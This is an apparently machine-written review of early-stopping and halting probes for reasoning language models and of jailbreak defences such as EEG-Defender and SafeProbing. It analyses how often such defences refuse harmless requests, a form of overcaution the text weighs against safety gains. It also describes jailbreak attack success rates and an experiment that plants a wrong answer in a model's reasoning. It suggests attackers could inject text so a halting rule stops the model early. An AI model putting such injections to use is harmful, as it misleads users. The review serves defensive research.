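*LYNX* (Akgül, Kalaycı and colleagues, 2025) shows these steps on a grade-school problem. A robe needs two bolts of blue fibre and half as much white, and the model has to give the total. The checkpoints are the words "hmm", "wait" and "alternatively". The model wrote "hmm" just after restating the question. The probe estimated a chance of about 0.84 that an answer forced at that point would be right, which was too low to stop. The model then added 2 and 1 and wrote "wait". The estimate there was close to 1, so the rule stopped the model with the right answer after 258 tokens. Without the rule, the model rechecked the sum repeatedly and gave the same answer after 1,105 tokens.

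### A probe for correctness

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes that can supply the confidence in the second step. They divided the reasoning of six open models into chunks that each reached an answer, and used another language model to check each answer against the key. They then trained a small network to predict whether the answer was correct from the last layer's state at the end of the chunk. The probes mostly scored above 0.7 on the kind of problem they were trained on, where 0.5 is chance, and the best scored above 0.9. Some of the information was available before the model had written its answer. For one model, the probe was 79% accurate at the end of a chunk and 14 points less accurate a tenth of the way through. Stopping the model when the probe was confident in an answer reduced the number of tokens by up to 24% without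 lowering accuracy.

A threshold makes sense only if the probe is calibrated, meaning that answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right about 90% of the time. On problems like those the probe was trained on, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was usually below 10 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues also tested probes for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had been trained on easier maths or logic questions. On problems from AIME, a school maths competition, the gap grew to between 25 and 31 points. An operator who sets a threshold using school arithmetic may get a very different error rate on competition problems.

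The maths probes also did poorly on logic questions, scoring 0.56 and 0.63. Poor transfer explains only part of this, since a probe trained on logic questions scored just 0.67 on them. The signal a halting rule would use seems to be weaker outside maths, at least in this model.

### What the LYNX guarantee covers

Akgül and colleagues train their probe on forced answers, so it estimates whether the model would be right if it stopped now. To set the threshold, they use conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a separate set of examples to keep errors below a chosen rate. It assumes that new cases resemble those examples. The user picks a confidence level $c$, such as 0.95. If $p$ is the probe's estimate, the published rule is

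$$\text{stop if } 1 - p \le q$$

where $q$ is set so that a share $c$ of the checkpoints with a right answer would pass.

The paper claims that this limits the share of early stops that produce a wrong answer. But the calculation of $q$ uses only checkpoints with a right answer, so it limits how often the rule misses a good chance to stop, not how often it stops at a wrong answer. The formula would also make the model stop earlier as $c$ rises, whereas in the experiments a higher $c$ made it stop later.

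The worked examples suggest that the program uses a different rule, which tests the labels "right" and "wrong" and stops the model only when it can exclude "wrong". This would fit the results, but the usual guarantee for such a rule limits the error rate across all checkpoints, not just those where the model stops. If the method may err at 5% of checkpoints and the model stops at 10% of them, half of the stops could be wrong without violating the guarantee.

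The measured results are more informative than the guarantee. The table shows results on MATH-500 when the model always writes its most probable token.

| Confidence level | R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, accuracy | Tokens saved | QwQ-32B, accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 68.0% | – | 91.0% | – |
| 0.97 | 74.6% | 26% | 91.4% | 14% |
| 0.95 | 76.2% | 36% | 90.8% | 22% |
| 0.90 | 75.8% | 47% | 89.0% | 29% |
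| 0.80 | 70.2% | 60% | 87.0% | 36% |
| 0.70 | 60.2% | 73% | 79.8% | 50% |

The smaller model's accuracy rose by up to 8.2 percentage points. The abstract's "12 points" is a relative increase of 12%. The larger model gained almost nothing at the strictest setting and lost accuracy at the looser ones. It solved 21 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024 without early stopping and 19 with early stopping at a confidence level of 0.95.

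### Fewer tokens or fewer reversals

The smaller model's gain may not come entirely from preventing reversals, because the averages also include chains that never produced a final answer. Akgül and colleagues do describe one reversal, in which the model found the right answer, kept going and ended with a wrong one. The problem of unfinished chains was worst in a third model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-8B, which used an average of 12,965 of its 13,000 tokens on grade-school problems. Many of its replies ran out of space and counted as wrong. With early stopping, its accuracy rose from 65.0% to 85.5% and its average token use fell to 1,046. This helps users, but a higher token limit or a forced answer at the limit might have provided some of the gain in accuracy.

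Deterministic output may have made such runaway reasoning more common, because a model that starts to repeat itself has no randomness to break the loop. When Akgül and colleagues used ordinary random sampling, early stopping typically preserved accuracy but no longer improved it.

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, deal directly with chains that never settle. On AIME problems, Qwen3-4B used about 12,000 tokens on average when it ended with the right answer and more than 25,000 when it ended with a wrong one. Their method forces an answer at each step $i$ and takes the average probability of its tokens as the confidence $c_i$. It stops when $c_i$ passes a threshold, which rises from 0.9 over the first two steps, or when too many unstable steps accumulate. A step is unstable if

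$$2c_i - c_{i-1} < 0.55$$

The left side is the confidence the next step would have if the latest change continued. If confidence falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the left side is 0.4 and the step is unstable. If confidence instead rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the left side is 0.8 and the step is not unstable. Early instability gets more weight because confidence tends to rise over time, even in chains that end in a wrong answer.

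The method used 25 to 50% fewer tokens than full reasoning at similar accuracy. Part of this saving comes from abandoning chains of reasoning that would probably have failed anyway, which reduces the tokens spent on errors but not the number of errors. The limit on instability scales with the average length of reasoning on each benchmark, so an operator would need to know roughly how much reasoning a new kind of problem takes.

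Boppana and colleagues report a larger saving for DeepSeek-R1. Stopping at 95% confidence kept 97% of the original performance on MMLU-Redux with 68% fewer tokens, and stopping at 80% confidence kept 97% on GPQA-Diamond with 50% fewer. The abstract gives savings of 80% and 30%, apparently at other thresholds. Stopping early did reduce accuracy slightly. For example, a model that originally answered 90% of questions correctly would answer about 87% correctly at 97% of its performance.

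Their probe can't be expected to prevent many reversals, because they trained it to predict the model's final answer, whether right or wrong. They also returned the probe's prediction as the answer instead of forcing the model to answer. A perfect probe would therefore reproduce every final answer, including wrong ones that replaced an earlier right one. The method could be more accurate than the model's final answers only if the probe sometimes mispredicted a wrong final answer and happened to pick the right one. Returning the probe's prediction also works only where the possible answers are known in advance, as in multiple-choice tests.

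One of their examples shows how stopping at high confidence can produce a wrong answer. The model was asked for the output of a line of code in Python 3, and the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that followed the rules of Python 2. A 90% threshold would have stopped the model there. At step 38 its reasoning identified the right version, and both the reasoning and the probe's prediction changed to the correct answer.

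### The ceiling on accuracy gains

In *Conserved Verdicts*, Zhou and colleagues measured how much accuracy any stopping rule could add in their tests. They replayed complete MATH-500 reasoning chains under various rules, giving each rule only the information available at each checkpoint. They counted each forced answer as 48 tokens.

| Rule | 1.5B model, accuracy | Tokens | 7B model, accuracy | Tokens |
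|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always finish | 77.3% | 2,808 | 77.5% | 3,015 |
| Oracle stopping | 79.1% | 1,713 | 80.0% | 1,836 |
| Alarm for predicted losses | 74.5% | 2,624 | 73.8% | 2,767 |
| Vote among forced answers | 71.8% | 3,087 | 65.0% | 3,315 |
| Agreement between forced answers | 65.5% | 1,625 | 61.3% | 1,535 |

Even with the answer key, stopping at the best checkpoint gained only 1.8 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.5 for the larger. Each gain amounts to two replayed chains, out of 110 and 80 respectively, and the 95% intervals extend down to zero. Oracle stopping had a much larger effect on token use, which it reduced by 39%.

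None of the practical rules improved accuracy while saving tokens. Zhou and colleagues tried 44 versions on the smaller model and 21 on the larger, including fixed cut-offs and published rules based on converging answers, voting and adaptive sampling. On the smaller model, the versions that saved tokens lost between 0.9 and 45.5 percentage points of accuracy. The smallest loss amounts to one chain out of 110, so that version may not actually be less accurate. Zhou and colleagues' own alarm, which used a trained model to predict when reasoning would start to damage the answer, lost 2.8 points on the smaller model and 3.7 on the larger.

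These limits apply to small models on maths problems with at most 4,096 tokens. Caldarella and colleagues' oracle gained up to 33 points on AIME2025, partly through luck, so the limit may be higher in other settings. A higher limit helps only if a rule can identify the right moment to stop without the answer key.

### How confident is confident enough

High confidence is no reason to stop if continuing would make the answer better still. Let $\pi$ be the commitment, the chance that the current answer is right. Let $\ell$ be the chance that the model loses a right answer if it continues, and $r$ the chance that it repairs a wrong one. The verdict, the chance that the final answer will be right, is then

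$$\Phi = \pi(1-\ell) + (1-\pi)r$$

Subtracting this from $\pi$ gives the accuracy gained by stopping:

$$\pi - \Phi = \pi\ell - (1-\pi)r$$

Stopping therefore helps only if

$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} > \frac{r}{\ell}$$

Zhou and colleagues found that their 1.5B model lost a right answer 3.6% of the time when it continued. Suppose, hypothetically, that it would also correct half of its wrong answers. Stopping would then raise accuracy only when confidence is above about 93%. It would gain 3.1 percentage points at 99% confidence and 0.9 at 95%, but lose 7.1 at 80%. Stopping at 80% can save many tokens, but it prevents more corrections than losses. This would explain why accuracy fell at the looser settings of LYNX.

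The real rates differ between questions, and a model's most confident mistakes may be the ones it is least likely to correct. The calculation still shows why one threshold won't suit every model. A model that rarely loses right answers needs a very high threshold, while one that often loses them, such as the heavily compressed model in Lotfi and colleagues' study, could stop sooner.

A forecast of the final outcome supplies only $\Phi$, so it can't determine when to stop. Many process reward models, which score the steps of a chain of reasoning, have the same problem. Developers often train them on the share of continuations that end correctly, which is also an estimate of the final outcome.

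An operator who pays for every token may also want to stop when continuing would help a little. If $\lambda$ is the price of a token in units of accuracy and $K$ is the expected number of tokens still to come, continuing is worthwhile only if

$$\Phi - \pi > \lambda K$$

A halting rule can therefore save computation while making answers slightly worse. That trade is usually acceptable for school arithmetic, but it is less acceptable if the model would have noticed that a request was dangerous had it kept generating tokens.

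### When a hint spoils the current answer

Zhou and colleagues also created a situation in which the current answer is usually wrong but the final one is usually right. At 90 points where the 1.5B model had the right answer, they inserted a sentence into its reasoning to the effect that it had made an earlier error and that a specific wrong answer was correct. They used a wrong answer the model had given on that problem, or else the whole number next to the right answer.

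When forced to answer immediately, the model was right 32.2% of the time and gave the planted answer 64.4% of the time. When it continued reasoning, its final answer was right 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% from the same points without the hint. It gave the planted answer in 5.0% of continuations.

Stopping just after the hint would have lowered accuracy by about 61 points. A forecast of the final outcome would hardly have changed, because the final outcome hardly changed. But a rule based on the current answer could have stopped the model at that point, particularly if the model gave the planted answer with high confidence. The experiment measured whether the answers were right, not how confident the model was in them, so it is unknown how often such a hint would trigger a real stopping rule.

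This is also a security problem. Someone who can get text into a model's reasoning, for instance through a document the model quotes, might plant a wrong answer that further reasoning would often remove, and rely on the halting rule to stop the model first.

### Limiting the harm from a corrupted context

Early exits can also protect a model from bad material in its prompt. Halawi and colleagues found that later layers often contribute the most to following false demonstrations. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) turns that finding into a halting rule. The model reads a question with some context and stops at the first layer where the probability of the most likely answer is at least a confidence threshold $\lambda$. If no layer reaches the threshold, the model answers from the question alone.

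To choose $\lambda$, Wynn and colleagues compare the two ways of answering on a calibration set:

$$L = \text{error with context and early exit} - \text{error without context}$$

On a question with one right answer, $L$ is 1 if the context turned a right answer into a wrong one, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 if it made no difference. A statistical test then selects a threshold at which the average of $L$ should stay below a chosen limit. With a limit of 0.05, bad context should lower accuracy by at most five percentage points on average, compared with no context.

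Wynn and colleagues tested the method on eight classification tasks with four Llama models and on a reading-comprehension task with an older model, T5-Large. The average loss stayed within the limit throughout. Earlier methods had treated every helpful context as a loss of zero, which made them very cautious. The new method rescales the losses so that helpful contexts still count in the model's favour. At a limit of 0.05, it ran 53% fewer layers on the classification tasks than the earlier approach.

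The change also weakens the protection. Suppose half the contexts are good and raise accuracy by 20 points, while half are corrupt and lower it by 20. The average loss is zero, which satisfies the limit, but everyone with a corrupt context gets much worse answers. Wynn and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds on average and leave rare but severe harms to future work.

In the reading task, the model discarded the context on only 3.0% of questions with a misleading passage and 0.9% of those with a helpful one. When it discarded a misleading passage, the answer without context was better than the early-exit answer 71% of the time. The method also forbids exits in the first half of the layers, which often assign high confidence to wrong answers, so stopping a network at its first confident layer is risky.

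"Safe" here means about as accurate as the model would be without the context. A model that helps with a dangerous request when it has no context would count as a safe baseline by this definition, so the guarantee doesn't cover refusal.

### Stopping only to refuse

Two other methods check for harm directly and stop the computation only to refuse. The earlier one, *EEG-Defender* (Zhao, Dou and Huang, 2024), averages each layer's internal states for harmful prompts that the model had refused, and separately for harmless prompts. A new prompt is then classified as harmful or harmless at each layer in the first three quarters of the model, according to which average its state is closer to. If roughly half or more of those layers classify it as harmful, the system refuses before the model generates any text.

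They chose the early layers because the states for successful jailbreaks in Vicuna and Llama 2 lay close to those for openly harmful prompts there. In later layers, the jailbreak states moved towards those for harmless prompts. This resembles a safe early judgment that later layers reverse. But the early layers may only have been responding to a dangerous topic, since the harmless prompts in the main test were ordinary requests that a topic detector could easily separate from the harmful ones.

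*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeProbing, a system that checks a reply while the model is writing it. At a random 20% of the tokens, SafeProbing appends "Note that this is" to a copy of the text so far and measures the probability of the continuation "illegal and unethical". If the average probability per token is above about 14%, the system stops the reply and returns a fixed refusal. A lightly retrained copy of the model does the checking, so the original model's writing is unaffected unless the system intervenes.

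| System | Model | Successful attacks before | Successful attacks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG-Defender | Vicuna 7B | 87.3% | 8.4% |
| EEG-Defender | Llama 2 7B | 27.1% | 5.7% |
| SafeProbing | Qwen2.5 7B | 69.0% | 4.9% |
| SafeProbing | Mistral 7B | 87.7% | 1.8% |

The two studies used different attacks and defined success differently, so the rows for one system can't be compared directly with those for the other.

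Both systems also refused some harmless requests. Vicuna answered 95.7% of 300 ordinary prompts without EEG-Defender and 89.0% with it, while Llama 2's share fell from 94.3% to 92.3%. SafeProbing was tested on XSTest's safe prompts, which are harder because they are meant to sound dangerous. It refused 18 of them with Qwen and 11 with Mistral.

The threshold strongly affects this balance. Without the retraining, raising SafeProbing's threshold from its strictest to its loosest setting increased successful defences for Mistral from 69.5% to 93.1%, averaged over three attacks, but also increased mistaken refusals from two to 51. Retraining improved both figures, to 97.8% and 11, so the gain can't be due to greater caution alone.

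The timing of the check also matters. On one attack against Qwen, a single check after the complete reply gave a safe result 28.8% of the time, barely better than the 26.7% with no defence. Checking at 5% of the tokens raised this to 93.1%. The signal was strongest just after the harmful text and faded as the model wrote other things. A halting rule that checks only the first token would miss harm that first appears mid-reply.

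### Halting probes in iterative models

Probes can also be used in models that repeat their layers. Aviss (2026), in *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2*, altered a 27-billion-parameter model so that each layer's state also feeds into the next position in the text. The model can run one to four passes for each token, but an outside system has to set the number because the model has no signal of its own that it has finished. Aviss trained a probe that predicts, from the state at the first generated token, whether the eventual answer will stay correct or become wrong if the model runs more passes on all later tokens.

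This prediction is more useful for a halting rule than a forecast of whether the final answer will be right, because it concerns the effect of the extra computation. But it is about accuracy, so a probe of this kind would need separate training and testing to be useful for refusals. Azizi and colleagues found that Ouro's exit gate ignored whether a request was harmful, which shows that a signal useful for accuracy doesn't automatically work for refusals.

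Aviss also reports a score of 61.1% on GPQA-Diamond when using the answer key to choose the best number of passes for each question. A comparable model without the added mechanism scores 15 points lower. But this method allows four attempts at each four-option question, and four independent random guesses would include the right answer about 68% of the time. A fair comparison would give the ordinary model four attempts too, and use the answer key to choose the best one.

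### When harmful requests are rare

A signal that looks accurate in a balanced test can produce mostly false alarms in real use. The best first-token probe in Ri and colleagues' study predicted whether the model would refuse with a balanced accuracy of 88%. Suppose a similar signal for identifying harm is right about 88% of harmful requests and 88% of harmless ones. If 1% of 10,000 requests are harmful, the signal would correctly flag 88 requests and wrongly flag 1,188.

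| | Flagged as harmful | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | 88 | 12 | 100 |
| **Harmless** | 1,188 | 8,712 | 9,900 |
| **Total** | 1,276 | 8,724 | 10,000 |

Only 88 of the 1,276 flagged requests, about 7%, are harmful. For half of the flagged requests to be harmful at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 12% to below 0.9%.

The results depend on which decisions the system makes final. Suppose the model would refuse 90% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones if allowed to finish, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the early signal's. These are the expected results of four policies.

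| Policy | Harmful requests that get help | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Always let the model finish | 10 | 99 |
| Stop on any early decision | 12 | 1,188 |
| Stop only on an early refusal | 1 | 1,275 |
| Stop only on an early decision to help | 21 | 12 |

Stopping on any confident decision is worse on both counts than letting the model finish, because it replaces a better judgment with a worse one. Stopping only on refusal has a clear safety benefit. The model still examines the 12 harmful requests that the signal missed, and on average it helps with only one of them. But this policy also refuses 1,176 more harmless requests than letting the model finish, or about 134 for every harmful reply it prevents.

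Refusing that many harmless requests might be reasonable when the danger is help with biological weapons, but absurd for questions about household chemicals. Better signals reduce the number. EEG-Defender would refuse about 660 more of the 9,900 harmless requests at the rate measured for Vicuna, and about 200 more at the rate for Llama 2.

A system could also use the flag to start a second check. If that check were also 88% accurate and made independent mistakes, requests flagged by both would include 77 harmful ones and 143 harmless ones. About a third of the refusals would then be justified, though 23 harmful requests would get past at least one check. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because two checks on the same model are likely to fail on the same requests.

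### When halting could serve as a safeguard

A halting rule meant for safety should stop the computation early only to refuse the request or pass it to a slower check. If the rule also allows the model to stop early and help, later computation can't correct an early failure to detect danger. When the aim is only to save tokens, an operator could allow early answers on subjects where a mistake does little harm and require the full computation elsewhere.

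The early refusal also has to be better than the decision the model would reach by continuing. Developers can test this by making the model answer at a given point in its reasoning and comparing that reply with the one it gives when it continues from the same point. Stopping is worthwhile if continuing mainly turns correct refusals into harmful help, but if continuing mainly corrects mistaken refusals, stopping makes the model less useful and no safer. They also need to weight the results by how common harmful and harmless requests are among real users.

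The threshold must also work on requests unlike those used to set it. The calibration errors that Zhang and colleagues report on AIME show how far confidence can depart from accuracy even within mathematics, and the statistical guarantees in LYNX and in Wynn and colleagues' work assume that new cases resemble the old ones. Attackers deliberately break that assumption, so a defence that works against prompts written to fool only the model still needs testing against people who know about the halting rule and write prompts to keep it from triggering.
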